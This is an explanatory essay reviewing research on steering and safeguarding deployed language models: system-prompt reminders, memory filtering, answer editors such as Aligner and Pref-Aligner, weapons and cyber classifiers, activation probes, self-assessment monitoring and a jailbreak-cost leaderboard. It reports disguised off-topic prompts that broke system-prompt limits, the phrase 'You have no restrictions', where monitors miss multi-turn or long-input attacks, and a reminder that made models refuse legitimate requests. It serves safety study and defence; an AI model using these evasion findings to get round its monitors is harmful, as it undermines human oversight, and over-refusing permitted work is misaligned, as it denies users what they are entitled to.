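The position of an instruction can matter as much as its content. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts that confined them to one of 21 narrow jobs, then asked them off-topic questions, both plainly and in disguise. An assistant for booking medical appointments declined to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. When the same problem was presented as a "mixed-number transaction" in a compliance audit, the assistant answered 17/2, which was harmless but broke the restriction in its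 system prompt.

Lei and colleagues suspected that the off-topic text weakens the system prompt's influence because it comes right before the model starts to write, so they put a reminder after it. One version tells the model to restate the request in its simplest form, which removes the disguise, before responding. The other begins "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". They scored the results with the harmonic mean of the share of legitimate requests accepted and the share of off-topic requests refused, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

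With the second reminder, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 53.9 to 95.0. It refused 85.4% of the disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate requests. But the same one-sentence reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate requests from 96.7% to 56.6% and lowered its overall score by 8.5 points. Gemma-3-27B's acceptance rate halved. Mistral-24B improved in English, but in Hindi its acceptance of legitimate requests fell from 66.6% to 18.6%. Part of the problem may be that a model can take "forget the above text" literally, as an instruction to forget the user's question.

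A reminder that asked for a restatement had a milder effect. With it, Flash-Lite accepted 81.9% of legitimate requests and its score rose by 3.7 points. GPT-5 gained about 3 points from either reminder. A deployer who wants the large gains has to test the exact reminder on the exact model, in each language that customers use.

### Choosing which memories the model reads

A system can also withhold a memory, so that the model never has to decide what to do with it. Hu and colleagues tested five methods that run after the system retrieves memories and before the model answers. Three prompt the model to assess whether the retrieved memories are relevant, using a reminder, self-criticism or worked examples with reasoning. The other two compress the memories into a shorter, more focused form. They tested each method with four memory systems and two models, for a total of 40 combinations.

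For GPT-4o-mini, the best combination of memory system and method raised the OP-Bench score by 20.0% relative to the same memory system without the method. The methods with the largest gains often lowered the assistant's score on a separate test of remembering facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. Self-criticism and one of the compression methods left memory about as good as before but raised the OP-Bench score by at most 6.7%.

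With plain retrieval, the least harmful of the four memory systems, this model scored 56.0. Even a 20% gain would raise that only to about 67, well below the 83.1 the model scored without any memory.

We would expect this trade-off from filters that select memories by relevance. A stricter filter removes useful memories along with useless ones, and it keeps the memories that do harm because they are relevant, such as the user's own sports injuries when he asks about a friend's. Supplying fewer memories doesn't solve this either. When Lu and colleagues cut the number from 16 to the 5 most closely related, misuse rose slightly in four of five models and fell only in GPT-6 Astra, from 14.7% to 11.7%.

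A better filter would check whether the memory should affect the current answer. Lu and colleagues have some evidence that such a filter could work. The classifier that labeled the preference relevant in nearly every situation also separately labeled whether to apply it. It labeled the preference as one to apply in 87.9% of the situations where the preference fitted and 25.2% of those where it didn't. The difference means that in at least 62.7% of pairs, it would have passed the memory along in the right situation and withheld it in the wrong one.

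No model came near that when writing its own answers. The best, GPT-6 Astra with the stricter instruction, reached 26.8% of pairs. Withholding a memory is quite effective, since models that never saw the preference seldom wrote answers that matched it. The filter would also turn the judgment into a yes-or-no choice, the form of the task that models handle well.

But Lu and colleagues tested the classifier without feeding its outputs to an assistant, so we don't know how much this would improve the answers. It would also drop about one useful memory in eight and require an extra model call.

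### Where system prompts give out

Most of these fixes add text to the system prompt. The shop's assistant soon has instructions to solve problems before applying preferences, check whether each memory applies, hold its position under pressure while staying warm, and discuss only coats. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed their system prompts less reliably as the number of rules grew. Some decline is expected because each added rule is another chance to fail. A model that follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, independently, will follow all 20 only 67% of the time.

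Those models are nearly two years old, and some later ones follow their instructions much better. In OffTopicEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused more than 95% of the disguised off-topic questions without any reminder. GPT-5 refused only 63.4%, although the system prompts listed forbidden topics, gave examples of refusals and included rules for resisting manipulation. The same system prompt can therefore restrict one model much more than another, and developers can train models to follow it more closely.

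One lapse can also lead to others. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources assistant built on Llama-3.3-70B in conversations where it had just answered a disguised off-topic question. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. The earlier answer becomes part of what the model reads, as an example of the assistant ignoring its rules. In long conversations, the system prompt's influence can fade even without a lapse.

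Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, looked for an explanation inside the models. They ran 100 ordinary questions through 17 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 different ones. Then they compared the activations at each layer with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X holds the activations for the question's tokens without the system prompt, and Y holds them with it, both with their averages subtracted. The bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. The result is 1 when the tokens keep the same pattern relative to one another, even if the prompt has rotated or rescaled the whole pattern. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered when its average score fell below 0.95.

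In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, altered 50.3% of layers on average, and prompts about format altered 44.5%. Safety instructions altered 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for trivial instructions. In the three largest models, safety instructions altered between 4.8% and 9.1% of layers. The instructions did reach the model, since a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the activations at any layer of the smaller models.

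Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions act only superficially, and that this explains why attackers keep getting around them. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured responses to ordinary questions, which an instruction to refuse dangerous requests shouldn't affect much. A rule about explosives, for example, shouldn't greatly change how a model processes the price of a coat. Testing whether safety instructions act deeply when they are needed would require repeating the measurements with harmful requests.

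Usama and Chang also report that safety instructions and an instruction telling the model "You have no restrictions" had almost identical layer profiles, with a correlation of 0.997. This means that both altered the same layers by similar amounts, but not necessarily in the same way. Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes, the drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, so equal changes in opposite directions score nearly the same. The correlation could therefore be this high even if one instruction moved the model toward refusing and the other moved it away.

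Models with a larger share of altered layers also varied the wording of their answers more across the 20 prompts, with a correlation of 0.761. This doesn't show that instructions with deeper effects are safer or harder to attack, because speaking like a Shakespearean actor changes nearly every sentence, while a refusal can depend on a small change near the end of the computation. Usama and Chang did test whether the altered layers affect the output, by replacing their activations with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than replacing activations in unaltered layers did. But they measured the share of code in answers to ten programming questions, which has little to do with refusing.

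### A system prompt that adapts to each request

A fixed system prompt applies the same wording to every request, so wording strict enough for an attacker also applies to everyone else. *Sysformer* (2025) describes a small added network that takes in the system prompt and the user's request, then adjusts the prompt for that request before the underlying model processes it. The network changes the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens as they enter the model's first layer, so the adjusted prompt is no longer made of words.

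During training, the developer gives the frozen underlying model harmful and harmless requests and adjusts only the small network, so that the model increasingly refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. In tests on five models, refusals of harmful requests rose by up to 80% and compliance with harmless ones by up to 90%. Those are best cases, but they show that both can rise, whereas a blunt written instruction often improves one and worsens the other.

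In a sense, Sysformer changes only what the model reads, but it works on embeddings, which can't be entered as text. Training its small network also requires passing error signals back through the frozen model. By the test of access, it is therefore a base-model fix, even though the model's weights never change. Someone who runs downloaded weights can use it, but a company that rents its model through an ordinary text interface can only change the text it sends.

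## When does rewriting the answer afterwards work?

In many of the failures so far, the user's preference was part of the input while the model worked out its answer. A system can avoid this by having the model answer the question without seeing the preference, then adapting the finished answer to the user. In the coat example, the model would work out the price in full and a rewriting layer would then cut the reply down to the total, so the user's preference for short answers couldn't affect the arithmetic.

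A rewriting layer can spoil good answers as well as improve bad ones, so its value depends on how often it does each.

### A small model that corrects larger ones

Okite and colleagues took the idea for Pref-Aligner from an earlier method with a different purpose. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to make other models' answers more helpful, harmless and honest. They collected answers to about 27,000 questions from open models such as Alpaca-7B and Llama 2. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers, leaving alone any that were already good. Each training example therefore has a question x, an original answer yₒ and a corrected answer y꜀, and training minimizes

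Loss(φ) = −E[log μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x)]

Here φ stands for the small model's weights, and μ is the probability it gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original answer. The loss falls as this probability rises. For a one-word correction, it is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9, so training makes the small model more likely to produce the correction.

The larger model's weights don't appear in this formula. If π is the probability that the larger model writes a given answer, the probability that the two models together produce the correction is at least

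μ(y꜀ | yₒ, x) × π(yₒ | x)

Training can't change π, but it can raise μ, which raises the product. So one trained Aligner can edit answers from many models, including models a company can only rent.

Aligner's training starts with a warm-up on examples in which the "correction" is identical to the original answer, before moving on to real corrections. It therefore learns to leave answers alone before it learns when to change them. The warm-up improved the final results. Ji and colleagues also found a direction in Aligner's activations that controls how heavily it edits. Subtracting this direction made Aligner copy the original almost directly, and adding it produced more rewriting.

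They trained editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each to 11 models, from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4, with no further training. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the answers before and after editing. The scores for helpfulness and harmlessness are net win rates (wins minus losses, as a share of all comparisons). An editor that improves 50 of 100 answers and worsens 22 scores +28%.

On two sets of provocative questions, the 7-billion-parameter editor raised harmlessness by 23.8% and helpfulness by 21.9%, averaged over the 11 models. The 68.9% helpfulness gain in the paper's abstract matches the average of two other tests, on empathy and on summarizing dialogue.

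| Editor's parameters | Harmlessness of GPT-4's answers, two question sets | GPT-4 on TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | +28.6%, +29.2% | −0.5 | +10.0 |
| 7 billion | +25.8%, +28.0% | −1.2 | +11.8 |
| 13 billion | +25.1%, +20.1% | −0.2 | +16.9 |

Editing made GPT-4's answers clearly less harmful by this measure, but no more truthful. The changes on TruthfulQA are too small to count as a decline, since 1.2 points is about ten of the test's 817 questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Ji and colleagues report a gain of 0.9 points for GPT-4 with the smallest editor. But the same editors made Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, considerably more truthful.

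Part of the contrast may come from how harmlessness and truthfulness are measured. Gentler wording can be enough for an answer to win a comparison on harmlessness, but an answer becomes more truthful only if its content changes. Aligner also made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer, and judges sometimes favor longer answers. However, human judges who didn't know which answer was which found a similar gain in harmlessness (25.4%, against 29.2% with GPT-4 as judge).

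The knowledge required probably explains the rest. An editor model can often detect an insulting or dangerous answer from the text alone, but detecting a false answer about a historical event requires knowledge of the event, and a model with 7 billion parameters had much less knowledge than GPT-4.

### When editing raises accuracy

Suppose the first answer is right with probability a. The editor spoils a right answer with probability b and repairs a wrong one with probability c. Then:

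Accuracy after editing = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Editing raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. This means (1 − a)c must be greater than ab, where a is the first model's accuracy, b is the share of right answers the editor spoils, and c is the share of wrong answers it repairs. Suppose an editor spoils 5% of right answers and repairs 15% of wrong ones. If the first model is right half the time, editing raises accuracy from 50% to 55%. If the first model is right 90% of the time, the same editor lowers accuracy to 87%, because there are few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil.

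In practice b and c also depend on the first model, and a strong model's remaining errors are likely to be hard to correct. The results for mathematics fit this pattern. Ji and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter editor improved Llama-2-7B-Chat by 12.8% on a set of competition-style problems, but improved GPT-4 by only 0.1%. It did not make GPT-4's results worse, probably because it had learned to copy the original answer when uncertain.

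### Answering first and personalizing second

Pref-Aligner has no specially trained editor. Okite and colleagues call the same model twice with different prompts. For the coat, it works like this:

1. The model receives the question and an instruction to be accurate, unbiased and helpful, but no preference. It writes a draft that goes from $240 to $192 to $201.60.
2. A second call receives the question, the draft and the stored preference for short answers. Its instructions are to adjust the draft "without re-answering the original query", and to return it unchanged if the preference is irrelevant.
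3. The second call returns "$201.60", along with a brief explanation of what it changed. The system shows the user only the answer.

If the stored preference were for vegan skincare, the user should get the full draft.

The table shows the results on PERG with one relevant preference. Robustness error covers both breakage and ignored preferences.

| Model | Robustness error | Relative change | Breakage rate | Preference failure |
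|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.6% → 6.8% | −46% | 10.8% → 3.7% | 3.2% → 3.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9.0% → 6.5% | −28% | 5.6% → 1.1% | 4.4% → 5.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 26.1% → 18.9% | −28% | 17.3% → 14.9% | 12.9% → 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.9% → 18.1% | −13% | 16.8% → 12.5% | 7.6% → 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.8% → 33.5% | −1% | 26.3% → 30.9% | 12.4% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.5% → 27.4% | +34% | 16.4% → 2.4% | 7.2% → 26.1% |
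| Janus-7B | 34.6% → 88.9% | +157% | 21.9% → 5.2% | 19.5% → 87.4% |

Okite and colleagues' main comparison includes only the first four models, all of which improved. The other three appear only in the appendix. They report an average improvement of 25% in one place and 20% in another, but their figures for the first four models average 29%. Even without Janus-7B, the average improvement across the other six models is only 14%.

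Pref-Aligner removed most of Llama-3-70B's factual errors but neglected the user's wishes slightly more often. The model's breakage rate fell from 5.6% to 1.1%. (The figure is 1.1% in the paper's tables but 1.3% in its text.) Its robustness error was still 6.5%. Wrong answers account for only 1.1 points of this, so the other 5.4 must be correct answers that ignored the preference, up from 3.4 points before the change.

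Some of that neglect may come from the grading. GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer followed the preference by comparing it with the answer written without that preference. If a draft was already short and the editor rightly left it alone, the judge would have seen two identical answers and may have decided that the model ignored the preference.

The breakage rate has a narrower meaning here than before. The 1.1% is roughly the rate at which the editor spoils a correct draft, which is b in the formula above. PERG counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a preference, and Pref-Aligner writes its draft without one. Because Okite and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, the draft should nearly always be right on these questions.

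For Mistral-7B that rate was 30.9%, higher than the breakage rate without any editing. It was the same when all the preferences were irrelevant and the editor should have returned every draft unchanged, so the preferences probably did not cause the breakage. The editor may have answered the questions again, or lost the chosen option while copying the draft into the required format.

Qwen3-8B and Janus-7B had the opposite problem, in that they seldom spoiled a draft but often failed to add the preference. Janus-7B's developers fine-tuned it from Mistral-7B to follow many kinds of user preference, so training a model to follow preferences when it writes an answer evidently doesn't teach it to add them when it edits one.

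Pref-Aligner did better when the user had several stored preferences, as most users of a real assistant would. With one relevant preference among five irrelevant ones, Llama-3-70B's robustness error fell from 20.9% to 6.8%, and Mixtral's from 44.9% to 18.9%. Even Mistral-7B improved, from 45.5% to 33.1%. The editor only has to compare the preferences with a finished answer, which seems easier than accounting for them while solving the problem. But the irrelevant preferences were easy to recognize because they had nothing to do with the questions.

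The benefit also carried over to written answers. On mathematics problems that require a full solution, Llama-3.1-8B's breakage rate fell from 23.8% to 9.4% and its preference failure from 46.6% to 7.6%.

### What an editor cannot repair

If the draft is wrong, Pref-Aligner will normally leave it wrong, because the editor's instructions forbid it to answer the question again. PERG can't show this, because its measures exclude such questions. The edit may also hide the error. Suppose the draft explains that a 20% rise and a 20% cut cancel out, and arrives at $210. A careful reader might catch the mistake in that explanation, but she would have no reasoning to check if the editor had shortened the reply to "$210".

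Repairing a wrong draft requires information that the first model lacked or failed to use. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out a general scheme in which one model writes an answer, a critic gives feedback on it, such as a recalculated total, and a third model rewrites the answer using the question, the original answer and the feedback. The quality of the critic limits the quality of the rewrite, and a critic that knows no more than the first model will miss many of the same errors.

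An editor also has trouble when the stored fact should change the answer's content. Suppose the assistant remembers that the user gets a 10% staff discount at this shop. Her total is then $181.44, and rewording a draft that says $201.60 won't correct it. Similarly, if a vegetarian asks what to cook tonight and the draft is a recipe for roast chicken, the editor would have to write a different recipe. That means answering the question again with the preference in view, which brings back the original risk.

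PERG excludes such cases by design, since its preferences concern only how an answer is presented. The results therefore show how well editing works on the preferences best suited to it. It would make sense for a deployer to sort stored facts first, sending preferences about length, tone and format to the editor and giving facts such as allergies, budgets and discounts to the model from the start.

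Sorting doesn't determine whether a preference should apply in a given case. Pref-Aligner's editor changes the draft if the preference is relevant, but in PairPref, the test with the market-hall coffee, relevance gave almost no indication of whether a preference should apply. For example, a draft written without the preference might sensibly recommend the house drip to someone whose credit covers nothing else. The editor would then receive the preference for only hand-poured coffee, correctly classify it as relevant, and have a reason to spoil the recommendation.

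Newer models can often make this judgment, but they make it less well when they also have to write the answer. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) tested four recent open models on labeling each stored preference as one to apply or one to suppress, first as the only task and then followed by an answer in the same response. On one of the three datasets, Ministral-3-8B correctly labeled 84% of the preferences to suppress when it only had to label them, and 19% when it also had to answer. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91% to 77%. A score that balances both kinds of label fell in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

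Jang and colleagues didn't test editing, but Pref-Aligner's second call has a similar structure, since one response has to contain both the judgment and the new text. The prompt also lists the edited answer before the explanation. A model that follows this order writes the edit before explaining whether one was needed, so the explanation can't guide the edit. It might work better to have one call decide whether to edit first, and another do the editing. Nobody seems to have tried this with Pref-Aligner.

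### How strong the editor has to be

A small editor takes little compute, but it may make a stronger model's answers worse. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival to Aligner called the Residual Alignment Model, retests Aligner with editors of 1 and 3 billion parameters. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) won 69.9% of comparisons on helpfulness against the dataset's preferred replies. With a 1-billion-parameter Aligner editing its answers, it won 52.1%. A DPO-trained Qwen2.5-14B fell from 72.1% to 59.1% with a 3-billion-parameter editor.

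Researchers promoting a rival method have less reason to get the best out of Aligner, and they trained these editors themselves on different data. Still, their explanation is plausible. The editors had learned to turn rejected answers into preferred ones, but most of the answers they received were already good. The formula predicts a loss in this situation unless the editor has learned well when to copy the answer unchanged.

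Using the model as its own editor avoids the mismatch in ability. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained more in helpfulness from criticizing and revising its own answers than from their 7-billion-parameter Aligner (26.6% against 17.5%), but less in harmlessness (15.3% against 26.9%). Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, trained separate editors for six kinds of harm, including violence, profanity and social bias. Ordinary Granite 3.3 models that were only prompted to correct the answer did about as well. The judges in that test considered only the harm in question, so a correction could win even if it no longer addressed the user's request.

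There seems to be no published test of Aligner or Pref-Aligner on the leading models of 2026. Campbell and colleagues published their test in September 2026, but they used the 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.3 as editors. A current model would probably spoil fewer drafts than Mistral-7B did, but it is much harder to guess whether it would still neglect preferences when editing, as Llama-3-70B did.

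### The wait for the first word

Assistants usually show an answer word by word as the model writes it. A rewriting layer that needs the whole draft prevents this. If the draft has 300 tokens and the model writes 60 per second, the user waits five seconds before rewriting starts.

An editor that runs as a separate model also has to process the conversation so far, which takes longer as the conversation grows. Campbell and colleagues avoid this delay by making their editors adapters on the model that wrote the draft. The adapters activate only after a marker at the end of the draft, so they can reuse the intermediate results that the unchanged model stored while processing everything before it. The editor's time to first token stayed constant as the number of turns increased, while with ordinary adapters it grew. Another adapter first checks the draft for harm, and a harmless draft can be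 sent unedited. But the user still has to wait for the draft, and only someone with the model's weights can add the adapters.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) shortens the wait by editing one sentence at a time. The main model writes a sentence, a small editor copies or rewrites it, and the main model continues from the edited version. The system can show the first sentence as soon as the editor has finished with it. In the paper's tests, Stream Aligner's delay before the first token was a tenth of Aligner's, and its time per token was 0.80 times Aligner's.

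Editing each sentence as it is written can also correct an error in reasoning before it spreads. If the main model writes that a 20% discount brings a $240 coat down to $200, the editor can change this to $192 before the main model calculates the tax. An 8-billion-parameter Stream Aligner raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.5 points. One with 2 billion parameters did about as well as an Aligner with 70 billion, presumably because the main model still did most of the reasoning. The editors were trained on corrected solutions to problems from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

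The safety results were much less consistent. Lou and colleagues report that a 2-billion-parameter editor improved Llama-2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, again as net win rates. Both figures come from a single setting for the number of correction rounds. At six of the seven lower settings, the edited answers were more harmful than the originals, by as much as 32.7%.

The Residual Alignment Model goes further and intervenes at every token. The large model proposes several candidates for the next token, a small module weighs them, and the system picks one according to the combined probability:

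P(token) = P_large(token) × P_small(token) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of these products over all possible tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The method does not have to wait for a draft. With a 1-billion-parameter module, the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69.9% to 71.0% on the helpfulness comparison where Aligner had lowered it to 52.1%. With only 300 test questions, a gain of 1.1 points could easily be chance, though the gain was 4.2 points with a second judge, GPT-4. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* acknowledges that both models must divide text into the same set of tokens. This rules out many pairings of open models and makes the method hard to use with a rented one.

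When these faster methods are used for user preferences, they can also cut out reasoning that the large model needs. Suppose the large model is about to answer the coat question and gives a 70% chance to "First", which would begin a worked solution, and 30% to "$", which would go straight to the total. A small module trained on short answers gives them 20% and 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.14 and 0.24, so the system now picks "$" 63% of the time. The large model then has to produce the total without having written down $240 or $192. Stream Aligner would have the same problem if its editor deleted those steps for brevity before the main model could use them. Neither method has been tested with PERG, so the size of this effect is unknown, but Pref-Aligner avoids it by editing only after the reasoning is finished.

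## What can checks and limits around the model stop, and what do they miss?

A check decides whether a request or an answer may go through, without trying to improve the answer. Recalculating the total would catch a wrong price for the coat, but most of the checks AI companies run are for dangerous requests, which arithmetic can't detect. These checks rely on classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to be harmful.

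The developer picks a threshold score above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, no threshold can catch every harmful text without flagging some harmless ones. This happens when legitimate work resembles misuse. For example, someone who asks how hackers got into Equifax in 2017 may be learning to prevent another breach.

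The choice therefore depends on how bad each error is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) chose the threshold that minimized a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. A developer using these weights would accept missing up to ten more of every hundred attacks to avoid one more false alarm per hundred ordinary requests. That may be sensible for hacking questions, since nearly all traffic is innocent, but a developer worried about biological weapons might choose very different weights.

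### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is harmful and what is allowed. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Because the answer classifier didn't receive the request, it could miss a harmful answer that looked harmless on its own.

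Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the request as the model writes it. This gave better protection but used 50% more compute. To reduce that, they put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. The first classifier can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself and only passes suspicious exchanges to the second.

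In the final version, the cheap classifier is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk break if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as detailed if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer.

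| System | High-risk breaks | Real traffic refused | Cost of computation (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is very large, but the gain in protection is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Together, the three newer systems had 8 breaks in 993,000 attempts. That is less than half the first system's rate, and the difference is harder to attribute to chance. However, the attackers didn't face the same questions, rewards or Claude model every time.

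The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% takes its starting figure from the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the fall from that rate is much smaller.

No attack on the final system got detailed answers to all eight questions in roughly 1,700 hours of attempts. No paid attack on the earlier two-stage system did either. But with substantial effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for that earlier system, meaning attacks that work on most of the questions in a domain. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends a good deal on who does the testing.

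### Probes that read the model's activations

The probe costs so little because the model has already computed the activations. At each token t, a linear probe multiplies the activations ψ by learned weights W and adds a constant:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token on a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

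Scores for single tokens are erratic, so during training the researchers averaged each score over 16 consecutive tokens to keep one odd word from getting a whole answer flagged. Their training labels also described complete exchanges, whereas the probe has to score unfinished ones. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that sentence as half-harmful. They therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, which allowed it to give a shared opening a low score.

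The probe made different mistakes from the text classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two text classifiers. By itself, though, it flagged more scientific requests that were harmless.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with the same model prompted as a classifier.

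| Test traffic | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | Probe selected by Google | Simple averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Missed attacks inside very long inputs | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
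| Missed attacks that another model had disguised | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The averaging probe failed on long inputs because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. Suppose a request is 900,000 tokens long, and the 50 harmful tokens score 4 while all the others score −1. The average is −0.9997, compared with −1 without the attack. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here is 4.

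A probe that keeps only the highest score can wrongly flag long harmless inputs, because a longer input has more chances to produce one stray high score. Two probes that kept the highest-scoring tokens flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless inputs, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining requests to Flash. It made fewer weighted errors than either did alone while sending Flash only about 8% of requests, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Google has since put probes based on this work into its Gemini products. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

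### Why most flags can be wrong

In a third kind of check, the model reviews its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has done this since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

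Self-assessment adds little computation because the system still has the intermediate results from writing the reply. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, reports that the extra computation is under 2%. According to the report, Anthropic trained Claude for the task, first on assessments written by a stronger Claude model and then with reinforcement learning. Self-assessment is therefore partly a base-model fix, although it serves as a check.

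On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That sounds accurate, but harmful conversations are rare. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, r the share of those that the check flags, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Then:

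Share of flags that are correct = rp ÷ [rp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A million conversations then include 100 harmful ones, of which the check flags 78. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags are correct, which is fewer than 1 in 100.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. If 1 in 100 were harmful, 44% of flags would be correct. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both miss.

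The same arithmetic applies to better classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flags 5 exchanges in 10,000. If 1 in 10,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one flag in five could be correct. A classifier with no false positives in testing can still produce many in use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that a classifier caught 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons in tests, with no false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 could easily flag none in a test of a few hundred, but would produce about a thousand false alarms in every million real conversations.

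False flags do less damage if they lead to a review instead of a refusal. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups each day's flags by organization and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety staff. If a harmless account has 100 conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of five or more flags is about 0.3%. An account with 100 harmful conversations would get about 78 flags. Real errors aren't independent, since a security researcher's conversations may all look suspicious for the same reason, but grouping still helps a great deal. One review found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

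Self-assessment works much less well when it is used to block conversations immediately. In a test that 凤凰网 describes, blocking flagged conversations lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a refusal know to try something else. Flagging conversations silently doesn't alert attackers, but it lets the harmful answer through.

Grouping requires records of past conversations, which some business customers don't allow Anthropic to keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that entered public beta in November 2026. It looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

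### Four deployed systems under the same attacks

Companies usually test their own safeguards, by their own definitions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) instead ran the same attacks against four deployed systems. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined here as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

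| System | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains; $24 for cyber alone |

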